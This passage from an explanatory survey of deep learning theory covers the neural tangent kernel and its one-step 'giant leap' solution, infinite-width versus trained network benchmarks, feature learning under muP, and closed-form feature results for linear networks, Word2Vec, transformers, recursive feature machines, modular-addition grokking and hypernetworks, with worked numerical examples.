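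The widths in such theorems can be very large. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, bound the gap between a finite network and its infinite-width kernel. Their result requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU. For gradient descent, the bound on the squared gap grows with the fourth power of training time (learning rate times number of steps) and is inversely proportional to width. Training twice as long therefore requires 16 times the width for the same guarantee. To guarantee the best possible error rate in one standard setting, the width has to grow like n²·⁵ for n examples. For 50,000 examples, that is more than 500 billion units per layer, ignoring constant factors. A narrower network may still follow the kernel closely, because the theorem shows only that these widths are sufficient.

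### The giant leap

If the kernel doesn't change during training, small steps are unnecessary. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) derive a single update, a "giant leap", that takes an infinitely wide network straight to the end of training.

Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. Let z₀ be the list of the network's starting outputs on those examples, and y the list of right answers, or labels. With the squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent adds ηK(y − z₀) to the training outputs. To fit every example at once, the step must satisfy

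ηK(y − z₀) = y − z₀

Usually no learning rate η lets one step replace all of training, because K makes the error on one example change the outputs on others. Suppose there are two training examples, K has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and both outputs start at 0. If the labels are 1 and 0, the step adds 2η to the first output and η to the second, even though the second was already correct.

Roberts and Yaida solve this by replacing the single learning rate with a table of rates, one for each pair of examples, and setting that table to K⁻¹, the inverse of K. The step then adds KK⁻¹(y − z₀), which equals y − z₀. This is a form of Newton's method, a technique for solving equations that needs only one step when the equation is linear. In an ordinary network, such a large step would overshoot or miss because the gradients would change during the step. Roberts and Yaida show that the terms describing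 this change shrink in proportion to one over the width, so they vanish as the width goes to infinity.

The same step determines the output on any new input x:

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)K⁻¹(y − z₀)

- f(x) is the fully trained network's output on x.
- f₀(x) is its output on x before training, when the weights are still random.
- k(x) is a row of kernel values between x and each training example.
- K⁻¹ is the inverse of the kernel table for the training examples alone.
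- y − z₀ lists how far each starting output falls short of its label.

Multiplying K⁻¹ by y − z₀ gives one coefficient per training example. Training changes the output for a new input by the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by the kernel value between the new input and the corresponding example. If the network has several outputs, such as one per class, the formula applies to each separately.

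In an example with the same K and starting outputs of 0, the labels are 1 and −1. The inverse of K has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so the coefficients are 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and −1/3 − 2/3 = −1. If a test input has the kernel row (1, 0.5) and its output also starts at 0, the trained network's output on it is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.

This is the linear-regression formula w = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀) again, with each example's gradient in place of its features. When weights outnumber examples, X⁺ is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and XXᵀ is the kernel table K. The fully trained infinite network therefore has the weights closest to its starting weights among all those that fit every training example exactly.

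### Why the steps in between cancel

Ordinary gradient descent also converges to 0.5 in this example. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the training outputs from 0 and 0 to 0.1 and −0.1, and the test output to 0.05. Each step leaves 90% of the previous error, so the next two steps add 0.045 and 0.0405 to the test output, and the total approaches 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

SGD reaches the same final value less directly. If it alternates between the two examples, one per step, with a learning rate of 0.5, the test output goes through 0.5, 0.125, 0.5, 0.406, 0.5 and 0.477, and the swings keep shrinking.

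Roberts and Yaida prove that this happens for any training set. Every step of GD or SGD changes the outputs through the same kernel, adding Kc to the training outputs and k(x)c to the output on x, where c is a list with one number per training example. The learning rate, the loss and the choice of batch affect only c. With SGD, c is zero for every example outside the batch.

Let C be the sum of these lists over all the steps taken so far. The training outputs are now z₀ + KC, and the output on x is f₀(x) + k(x)C. A giant leap from this point adds

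k(x)K⁻¹(y − z₀ − KC) = k(x)K⁻¹(y − z₀) − k(x)C

The last term cancels the k(x)C that the earlier steps added. This leaves f₀(x) + k(x)K⁻¹(y − z₀), the same output as a leap from the start. If the earlier steps already fit every training example, the final leap changes nothing. Ordinary training that fits every example therefore ends at the same function as the leap, whichever steps it took. Roberts and Yaida call this algorithm independence.

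The trained network's predictions still depend on its starting outputs. If the random starting weights had given 0.5 and 0 on the two training examples and 0.2 on the test input, the trained network would output 0.45 on the test input instead of 0.5. Two infinitely wide networks can therefore fit the same training data and give different outputs on other inputs. Over many random starts, the starting outputs average to zero, and the mean prediction is k(x)K⁻¹y.

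The labels and the kernel matter too, and the kernel depends on some choices that people usually count as part of training. For example, it changes if the biases have a different learning rate from the other weights, or if some layers train faster than others.

The argument does not cover Adam, because Adam rescales the step for each weight by an amount that changes during training. Even in the two-weight linear model, Adam ended at a different solution from gradient descent. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) develops a separate infinite-width theory for adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

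The argument also assumes that training ends with an exact fit. Training with cross-entropy loss and ordinary class labels never reaches one, because the loss keeps falling as the output for the right class grows towards infinity. Roberts and Yaida note that practitioners often stop such training early, which in effect gives the outputs finite targets. Cross-entropy leads to the same function as squared error only if both have the same finite targets.

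### Comparisons with trained networks

With the formula, researchers can test an infinitely wide network on real data. *Neural Tangents* (2019) presents a software library that computes the kernel from a description of the architecture, and then the predictions of the fully trained infinite network.

Arora and colleagues tested convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared trained networks, which had 1,024 channels per layer, with the exact kernels of their infinitely wide counterparts. Some of the networks used global average pooling, which averages the last hidden layer over all positions in the image. To keep the comparison fair, they left out common aids such as weight decay and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). The test accuracies were:

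| Layers | Trained, no pooling | Infinite, no pooling | Trained, pooling | Infinite, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

With three layers, the infinite networks did better than the trained ones, but the trained ones gained much more from depth. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the trained network's accuracy by almost 16 points and slightly lowered the kernel's. With pooling, the best kernel was about six points behind the best trained network. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits, and that theories based on the NTK can't fully explain why neural networks work so well.

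*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger set of comparisons on CIFAR-10. In the simplest setting, with a small learning rate and no weight decay, the NTK for fully connected networks reached 58% accuracy, and the trained network reached 48%. For convolutional networks with pooling, the NTK reached 77% and the trained network 80%.

Much of the kernel's advantage over fully connected networks came from the networks' random starting outputs, which add noise to a single network's predictions. Averaging the predictions of 64 trained networks removed most of this noise and raised their accuracy to 58% as well. The same averaging raised a pooled network's accuracy by about four points, which put it further ahead of its kernel.

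Lee and colleagues also found that two common training practices break the match between wide networks and kernels. One is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the leap finds the solution closest to the starting weights. The other is a large learning rate. Above a critical value, the linear approximation would diverge, but a real network can settle in a region where the loss curves less sharply. Both practices usually improved accuracy. In one case, combining weight decay with early stopping raised the accuracy of an unpooled convolutional network from 61% to 76%, compared with 67% for its kernel. Algorithm independence is therefore a poor guide to networks trained in the usual way, because some training choices that would be irrelevant under it improve accuracy in practice.

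Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*. They expanded the CIFAR-10 training set to 20 times its size with altered copies of the images and reached 91.2% accuracy, at the time the best result for any pure kernel method. A trained network of the corresponding type reached 96.0%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes, where the kernel method reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

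The kernels did better on some scientific data. Adlam and colleagues reported that a kernel predicted the biological activity of small molecules with an average precision of 0.265, while comparable trained networks scored 0.202 to 0.227. A more specialised network had reached 0.301. The kernel beat the best published result on three of six tests of predicting how mutations affect a virus's protein shell, and fell short on the other three. Perhaps a fixed measure of similarity is enough for problems like these, or there is too little data for a trained network to find a better one.

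### The cost of the leap

A single step can still require a lot of computation. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the table K has 2.5 billion entries. Doubling the number of examples quadruples the size of K and multiplies the work of inverting it by about eight.

In practice, computing the entries can take even more computation than inverting the table. With pooling, each entry requires comparing every pixel position in one image with every position in the other. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU hours to compute one such kernel for all of CIFAR-10. Adlam and colleagues estimate that each entry would take 2,401 times as much computation at 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, as at CIFAR-10's 32 × 32.

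Some kernel tables are also so close to having no inverse that rounding errors spoil the answer. Lee and colleagues saw this with pooled networks and only about 10,000 examples in standard 32-bit numbers, and they needed 64-bit numbers to avoid it. Such tables also make training by small steps extremely slow. Their linearised version of the pooled network, which keeps its starting gradients throughout, still fitted less than 90% of the training images after more than 10 million steps.

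For their largest dataset, 5 million images generated to resemble CIFAR-10, Adlam and colleagues had to store a table of kernel values that took up about 100 terabytes. They used conjugate gradients, a method that improves an approximate solution step by step, rather than inverting the table. At this scale, the calculation was therefore no longer closed-form in practice.

The result is also less convenient to use than a trained network. It is a function rather than a finite list of weights, and each new prediction requires kernel values between the new input and every training example, whereas a trained network can make predictions without its training data.

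### Why the hidden layers learn nothing

The property that lets one step replace training also limits what the network can learn. In the example with n hidden units, each weight moves by about 1/√n, so each unit computes almost the same function before and after training. Roberts and Yaida calculate that the mean and variance of the change in a deep network's last hidden layer both shrink in proportion to one over the width. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden layers represent the data after training exactly as they did when their weights were random, so there is no feature learning, the term for changes in these representations during training.

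Jacot and colleagues point out that the tiny changes in the hidden layers add up to a significant effect on the output, so the lower layers do help to fit the labels. But the kernel, and therefore the network's measure of which inputs are similar, is fixed before training begins.

One way to check how much these tiny changes help is to train only the last layer and leave the hidden layers random. At infinite width, this gives a different kernel, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Lee and colleagues found that it usually did better than the NTK, though the NTK should do better if training the hidden layers taught the infinite network something useful. With pooling, the best CIFAR-10 result was 84.8% for the NNGP kernel and 83.7% for the NTK, and the NNGP kernel took about half the computation and memory.

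The lack of feature learning is a particular problem when people train a network on one task and reuse its hidden layers for another, as they do with language models. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called this "a fatal weakness of the NTK theory" and demonstrated it with Word2Vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers so that similar words get similar lists. In the NTK limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random, whereas in networks that learned features, the cities and states formed separate groups.

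### Infinitely wide networks that do learn features

The scaling of the network, rather than its infinite width, prevents feature learning. In the network with n hidden units, we can divide the output by n instead of √n and multiply the learning rate by n. The gradient for each weight is then about 1/n in size, so the larger learning rate keeps the steps from shrinking as the network grows. With 10,000 units, typical weights must change by around 1, rather than 0.01, to raise the output by 1. The hidden units therefore change during training, which changes the kernel.

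This scaling, called mean-field scaling, also removes the random starting outputs. Dividing the sum of n random terms by n gives a number close to zero when n is large, so in the limit every network starts from the same function.

Yang and Hu extended the idea to deeper networks with the maximal update parametrisation, or muP. It sets the size of the starting weights and the learning rate in each layer so that every layer changes as much as possible while the outputs stay bounded. For a network with one hidden layer, muP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that, among stable scalings of this general type, only muP satisfies the paper's condition for feature learning as width grows. The result also covers optimisers such as Adam.

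Yang and Hu prove that, for scalings of this type, if training stays stable and changes the function at all, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The usual way of setting up a network leads to a fixed kernel in this limit, because its learning rate has to shrink as one over the width to keep training stable. Finite-width networks with this scaling can still learn features, but they do so less as they get wider.

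The giant leap can't be used for muP, because the proof of algorithm independence used the same K for every step, and under muP each step changes K for the next. Yang and Hu can still compute the infinite-width limit exactly by following training one step at a time. They tested this limit on Word2Vec and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters where a network has to learn each new class from a few examples. On both tasks, the infinite network with feature learning did better than the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks' results approached those of the infinite network as width increased.

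There is also evidence that this limit describes networks of practical size. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared muP networks of different widths throughout training. On the 5 million generated images, networks with a width of 128 or more had nearly the same loss as much wider ones throughout one pass through the data. Their outputs on individual test images and their hidden-layer representations were also similar. Harder tasks needed greater width, about 512 for ImageNet and about 4,000 for a transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

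On harder tasks, the narrower networks gradually fell behind the wider ones as training continued. Random starting weights explained only part of the gap, because averaging the outputs of many narrow networks still gave worse results than a single wide one.

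## Can a formula reproduce the features that training learns?

The kernel formula for infinitely wide networks works only because their hidden layers learn nothing. No comparable general formula exists for networks that learn features, but researchers have calculated the learned features in several special cases. Some of these calculations replace gradient descent, while others only describe what it does.

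### Two layers without an activation function

A deep linear network has hidden layers but no activation function, so each unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged. The network computes a linear function no matter how many layers it has, as linear regression does. But its training is more complicated than linear regression's, because the weights of different layers multiply one another, as u and a did in the one-unit ReLU network.

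Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found equations that describe the whole course of training for such a network with one hidden layer. They assume squared error, very small steps, and input features that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Training then depends on the data only through the table of correlations between inputs and right answers. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into patterns called modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength s. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

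For suitable starting weights, the modes do not affect one another, and two numbers describe the network's progress on each. These are a, the size of the mode's weights into the hidden layer, and b, the size of its weights out of it. With time measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate, they change at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value u₀ to s:

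u(t) = s × e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + s/u₀)

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so the network learns strong modes first. If two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at u₀ = 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its final value at time 1.33 and the weaker one at 3.45. At time 2, the network has learned 98% of the stronger mode and 5% of the weaker one.

If there are fewer hidden units than modes, training keeps only the strongest modes, one per unit. Saxe and colleagues' equations have no bad local minima where training could get stuck. We can therefore skip training and compute the final function from the singular value decomposition. Software also computes this decomposition iteratively, so the result isn't strictly closed-form, but it needs no gradient descent. The starting weights affect only how each product ab divides between the two layers, because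 a² − b² stays constant during training.

Random starting weights don't keep the modes completely separate. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, small random weights still gave learning curves close to the formula's predictions, and so did a network with an S-shaped activation function. They warn that the result for the S-shaped function probably depends on the problem.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) lists squared error, orthogonal inputs and small enough starting weights as the conditions for these solutions. It focuses mainly on cross-entropy because language models normally use it. It also gives a weighted squared error under which the network learns all the modes at the same time, so the strongest-first order depends on the loss. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach towards ReLU networks by analysing modules built from linear networks.

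### Word embeddings from a table of counts

Word2Vec, which Yang and Hu used to show what fixed kernels miss, is also a two-layer linear network. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training raises the inner product of two embeddings (the sum of the products of their matching entries) when the words occur near each other, and lowers it for randomly paired words.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the Word2Vec loss with a polynomial approximation and chose a convenient weighting of the word pairs. Minimising this loss means making the inner products match a table M as closely as possible. For words i and j, the simplest version of the table has the entry

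Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would if words were placed at random. The formula gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for a pair that occurs three times as often as it would at random, 0 for a pair that occurs as often as it would at random, and −2 for a pair that never occurs.

The best embeddings with d numbers per word come from the d strongest eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its strength. These eigenvectors correspond to the modes above. Gradient descent from very small weights learns them one after another, strongest first, and reaches the same embeddings up to a rotation that leaves all inner products unchanged. For random starting weights, Karkada and colleagues derive this result by dropping terms that become small, and they leave a fully rigorous proof to future work.

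The formula was tested on 2 billion tokens (words) of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and an embedding of 200 numbers for each word. One test used the embeddings to complete analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Another compared them with human ratings of how related two words are.

| Method | Analogies correct | Agreement with human ratings (WordSim353) |
|---|---|---|
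| Word2Vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.698 |
| Approximate loss, trained | 65.1% | 0.682 |
| M, factorised directly | 66.3% | 0.683 |
| Positive PMI, factorised directly | 50.6% | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorised directly | 8.4% | 0.221 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ). It exactly minimises the Word2Vec loss when the embeddings can have as many dimensions as necessary. With only 200 dimensions, factorising PMI works very badly, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity for pairs of words that almost never occur together, and the fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs. Positive PMI, which replaces negative values with zero, does well enough on the human ratings but not on analogies.

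Karkada and colleagues explain that the unrestricted minimum of the loss is far from what gradient descent reaches in a realistic time. A formula for that minimum can therefore be a poor predictor of what training finds. Their own formula is less faithful to the loss than such a formula, but much closer to the trained embeddings.

Building and factorising M took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, which was often faster than training. The method replaces gradient descent with word counts and a matrix decomposition. But it assumes that each word has the same embedding whether it is the central word or a neighbour. It also needs the special weighting of word pairs, because the factorisation problem is NP-hard with arbitrary weights.

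### The first steps of a transformer

Word counts also determine the early weights of some transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens. In their attention layers, an attention matrix sets how much each token draws on each earlier one, and a value matrix determines what information those earlier tokens contribute. An output matrix then turns the result into a prediction of the next token.

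Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated these matrices for transformers made only of attention layers. With starting weights near zero, the network gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, 1/V. The first gradient step then changes the output weight between tokens i and j in proportion to

Bᵢⱼ = P(i) × P(j | i) − P(i)/V

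The first term is how often j directly follows i in the text, and the second is how often it would follow i if every token were equally likely to come next. While the predictions have barely changed, each step adds almost the same amount to the output matrix, so after s steps with learning rate η the matrix is close to sηB.

The other matrices start to grow later because their gradients depend on weights that are still close to zero. The value matrix is approximately ½s(s − 1)η² times a product of B and a table of which words tend to appear earlier in the text, such as "pond" before "fish". The attention matrix grows with the fourth power of η and depends on BᵀB, which has high values for pairs of words that tend to follow the same words, such as "they" and "she".

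The theorem covers only the very beginning of training. For a network with L layers, sequences of T tokens and a learning rate of η, the number of training steps s can be at most the smaller of 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L), divided by η. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 200-token sequences from simple children's stories, with a learning rate of 0.005. For these settings, the theorem guarantees the formula for only five steps.

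The match lasted much longer in practice. Over 100 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between the calculated and trained matrices never fell below 0.998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. With a learning rate ten times as large, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so these figures measure only how well the formula predicts their direction.

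Im and colleagues also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model whose developers published its weights from many points in training. Early in training, the model's associations between words closely matched the formulas in nearly every layer. They later diverged, starting in the earlier layers. The formulas describe the start of training well, but the finished model contains much more than these word associations.

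### Features from repeated kernel solves

Recursive feature machines learn features from any labelled data without gradient descent on weights. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced them. These machines fit the data with a kernel, as the infinite-width formula does, but they keep updating the kernel through a table M:

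1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all input features count equally.
2. Compute the kernel K(x, z) = exp(−γ × distance) for every pair of training inputs, where the squared distance is (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) and γ is a constant. Then solve one linear system to fit the training labels.
3. At each training input, compute the gradient of the fitted function with respect to the input. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get a table, and average these tables over the training data. The result is the new M.
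4. Go back to step 2 with the new M, and repeat a few times.

The table in step 3, called the average gradient outer product (AGOP), shows which changes to the input affect the prediction most. Suppose the fitted function is 3x₁, which does not depend on a second feature, x₂. Its gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so the new M has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 0). Under this M, the distance between two inputs that differ only in x₂ is zero, so the next kernel treats them as identical.

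This method still improves its answer over repeated passes and uses gradients. It takes those gradients with respect to the inputs, only to measure which features matter. Each pass fits the data by solving a linear system, and no step updates weights by gradient descent on the loss.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose the AGOP because of a pattern they found in trained networks. If W is the table of weights entering a layer, WᵀW shows which combinations of the layer's inputs the network amplifies. They proposed that WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP for the same layer, a claim they called the deep neural feature ansatz. In five-hidden-layer networks trained on 121 datasets, the median correlation between the two was above 0.85. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the recursive method's strongest feature correlated above 0.99 with the strongest first-layer feature of a trained network.

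The recursive method can also pick up the same misleading clues as a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to the corner of pictures of trucks and aeroplanes, and the star's colour indicated which of the two the picture showed. The method fitted the training pictures perfectly from the first pass, but its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as M gave more weight to the star. A trained network's test accuracy made a similar late jump, from about 80% to 99.4%.

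On the 121 datasets, which are tables of measurements rather than images or text, recursive feature machines averaged 85.4% accuracy and neural networks 79.4%. The recursive method took 40 minutes in total, compared with five hours for the networks. Learning features by updating M accounts for only 1.6 points of the six-point lead, since the same kind of kernel with M fixed reached 83.8%. The method also learns only a reweighting of the original inputs, which corresponds to a network's first layer, and has no counterpart to the features of deeper layers.

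Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, constructed settings where the ansatz is provably false. They derived an alternative from the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero when training has converged. For a network with weight decay of strength λ and n training examples, every weight matrix then satisfies

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. This equation must hold wherever training converges, but we can't compute the weights directly from it, because the right side depends on them too. Using it in place of the AGOP gave nearly the same accuracy on the tabular data, 85.2% compared with 85.1% for the AGOP. For prediction, then, it may not matter much which of the two rules is exactly right.

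### Explicit weights for modular addition

In modular addition, sums wrap round as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 with modulus 12. Small networks trained on part of the addition table often show grokking. Their accuracy on new examples stays low long after they have fitted the training data, then rises quickly. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found grokking in a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent on about half of the table. He also wrote down weights that solve the problem without training.

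Gromov's network has one input for each possible value of the first number n and one for each value of the second number m. Each hidden unit squares its weighted sum, and there is one output for each possible answer q. For modulus p, hidden unit k has these weights:

- from the first number n: cos(360° × kn/p + φₖ)
- from the second number m: cos(360° × km/p + ψₖ)
- to the answer q: cos(360° × kq/p + φₖ + ψₖ)

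The angles φₖ and ψₖ are random. Squaring the sum of two cosines, cos A + cos B, produces the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The first part is a wave that depends on n + m. Multiplying it by the output weight produces a term without the random angles, ½cos(360° × k(n + m − q)/p), which is largest when q is the right answer. The other terms still contain random angles, and they nearly cancel when there are many hidden units.

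Modulus 3 needs only six hidden units if we choose the angles by hand. All six can use k = 1, with φ going from 0° to 300° in steps of 60° and ψ = 4φ. For the sum 1 + 2, the unit with φ = 60° receives cos 180° + cos 480° = −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so its hidden output is 2.25. Its weight to the answer 0 is cos 300° = 0.5, and it therefore adds 1.125 to that answer's score. The full calculation is:

| φ | Hidden output | Added to answer 0 | Added to answer 1 | Added to answer 2 |
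|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 60° | 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 | −2.25 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 240° | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| 300° | 2.25 | 1.125 | −2.25 | 1.125 |
| Total | | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The network correctly answers 0, and for the other eight sums the right answer also scores 3 and the wrong ones −1.5. A larger modulus needs several values of k, because with modulus 97 and k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 99.8% as high as the right one.

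Gromov's formula uses no iteration, gradients or training data, but he derived the weights from the rule for addition, so applying the formula requires knowing the rule. It extends to any sum of a function of n and a function of m, such as n² + m². Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although networks can learn it. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues instead trained a network to produce weights for modular addition with a given prime modulus. The network was almost perfect on primes used in its training but did less well on others.

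Training produces approximately the same solution as the formula. In Gromov's experiments, both gradient descent and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, produced wave-like weights. The angle in the output weight was usually close to the sum of the other two angles, as in the formula. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units than the formula needs, because training can adjust the angles so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they do with random angles. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the formula to sums of more than two numbers and again found similar weights in a trained network.

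The activation function affects the shape of the waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports square waves in the input weights of ReLU networks, and tests hand-built square-wave and cosine weights over 40 random seeds. With ReLU, square waves into the hidden layer and cosines out of it gave the highest accuracy at every width. With squaring units, cosines both into and out of the hidden layer worked best. The paper suggests that training may favour the shape that works better with the activation function.

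### Grokking without gradient descent

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic in *Emergence in non-neural models*. With modulus 61, accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for about eight passes and then quickly rose to 100%. The method fits the training data exactly on every pass, so the training loss was zero throughout. This delayed rise in accuracy, known as grokking, therefore doesn't require gradient descent or a falling training loss.

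The feature table M improved gradually before the jump. Each entry links a value of the first number to a value of the second, and in the finished table it depended only on their sum or difference, modulo 61. Each row was therefore a shifted copy of the row above, a structure called circulant. For multiplication and division, the same structure appeared after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Networks trained with AdamW also had this structure, and the correlation between their first-layer features and the square root of their AGOP was 0.92 to 0.96.

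To test whether this structure was enough, Mallinar and colleagues filled one column of a table with random numbers and shifted it to make the other columns. They transformed the inputs with this table and gave them to an ordinary kernel machine. A single solve then generalised better than the recursive method, which had to learn the structure. With the same transformation, neural networks trained on 17.5% of the examples reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks given the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000. Most of the difficulty in this problem lies in finding the features, since one linear solve is enough once they are available.

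Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel with suitable circulant features, fitted to every possible subtraction example, computes its answers by multiplying waves, much as Gromov's network does. Earlier studies had found that trained networks also use this method. This agreement was not guaranteed, because infinitely many functions give the right answers for whole numbers but differ on other inputs.

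### Predicting training with fewer variables

Another way to save work is to follow a few summary quantities during training instead of every weight. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a model whose output is the product of two weights, a and w, and whose target output is 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give an output of 1, but the output starts to rise at a rate of 2 from the first pair and 4.25 from the second. The output alone therefore isn't enough to predict the rest of training. Adding a² + w² is enough, but it saves no work here because it replaces two weights with two other numbers.

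For a wider network trained on few examples, the outputs on those examples can be predicted from far fewer numbers than the network has weights. Wang and colleagues used a network with 240 ReLU units, 720 weights and three training inputs. Hidden units that respond to the same training inputs form a group, and five averages over each group determine how the network's outputs on the training inputs will change. With three groups, that makes 15 numbers. Predictions from these numbers matched the training outputs to within about 10⁻¹³, while a forecast that kept the starting NTK fixed grew steadily worse.

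The 15 equations are exact only while no hidden unit starts or stops responding to a training input, and a computer still has to solve them step by step through time. They also describe only the outputs on the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that an exact summary of this network's outputs on every possible input would need at least two-thirds as many numbers as the network has weights.

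Other reductions become exact as the number of input features approaches infinity. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) derives a small, complete set of equations for a convolutional network trained on a new example at every step. But *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) shows that if the hidden layer grows along with the input, the equation for each summary quantity involves all the others.

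*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) gives an example, for a class of attention models, in which no finite set of equations can reproduce every possible course of training. Truncating the infinite set still gives a good approximation, because the error shrinks exponentially as more equations are kept.

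## Can one network predict the trained weights of another?

Each formula for learned features needed its own derivation and covers only one kind of problem. We can also learn a rule for turning tasks into weights by training a second network on many tasks until it outputs suitable weights directly. A network that outputs another network's weights is called a hypernetwork.

Suppose a model has one weight w and outputs wx. Each task has one training example, with input 2, and the tasks differ only in the right answer y. The hypernetwork has one adjustable number h and outputs w = hy. To train h, we compute the model's loss with the generated w and pass the gradient back through w to h. With half the squared error, a learning rate of 0.1 and y = 1, h moves from 0 through 0.2 and 0.32 towards 0.5. After that, a new task needs no training. If y is 6, the hypernetwork outputs w = 3, and the model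 outputs 2 × 3 = 6.

The hypernetwork has learned the formula w = y/2, which is right only for tasks like those it was trained on. If the input is 3 and the right answer is 6, the hypernetwork still gives w = 3, and the model outputs 9.

We could also train a separate model for each task and then fit h to the trained weights, such as w = 0.5 for y = 1 and w = 1 for y = 2. Large weight generators use one of these two approaches or a mixture of both.

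### Weights for an unseen architecture

In 2021, Knyazev and colleagues built a hypernetwork that takes an architecture as input, represented as a graph with a node for each operation. Information passes between connected nodes, and the hypernetwork outputs the weights for each node. According to *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026), which argues for treating trained weights as data, the hypernetwork learned from a million architectures and could predict all 24 million weights of a ResNet-50 in one pass. The predicted weights gave 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the right class was among the top five guesses 50% of the time.

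That is much better than chance, but the trained network in Adlam and colleagues' kernel comparison reached 96% on CIFAR-10. A 2023 successor produced weights that performed better than those from one pass of SGD through the training data, but one pass is only the start of normal training. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that people therefore use such hypernetworks mainly to choose starting weights and compare candidate architectures.

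### Forecasting a run or reusing an old one

We could start training normally and forecast where the weights will end up, instead of predicting them from nothing. This is easy for the two-weight linear model, whose second weight went through 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each step is half the size of the one before, so the remaining steps add up to 0.25 and the weight must end at 2.

Training is less regular in deeper networks. In Saxe and colleagues' deep linear network, a weak mode can still be speeding up when a strong one is almost fully learned, so the same extrapolation would give no sensible end point. A forecaster for such networks needs information about what usually happens later in training.

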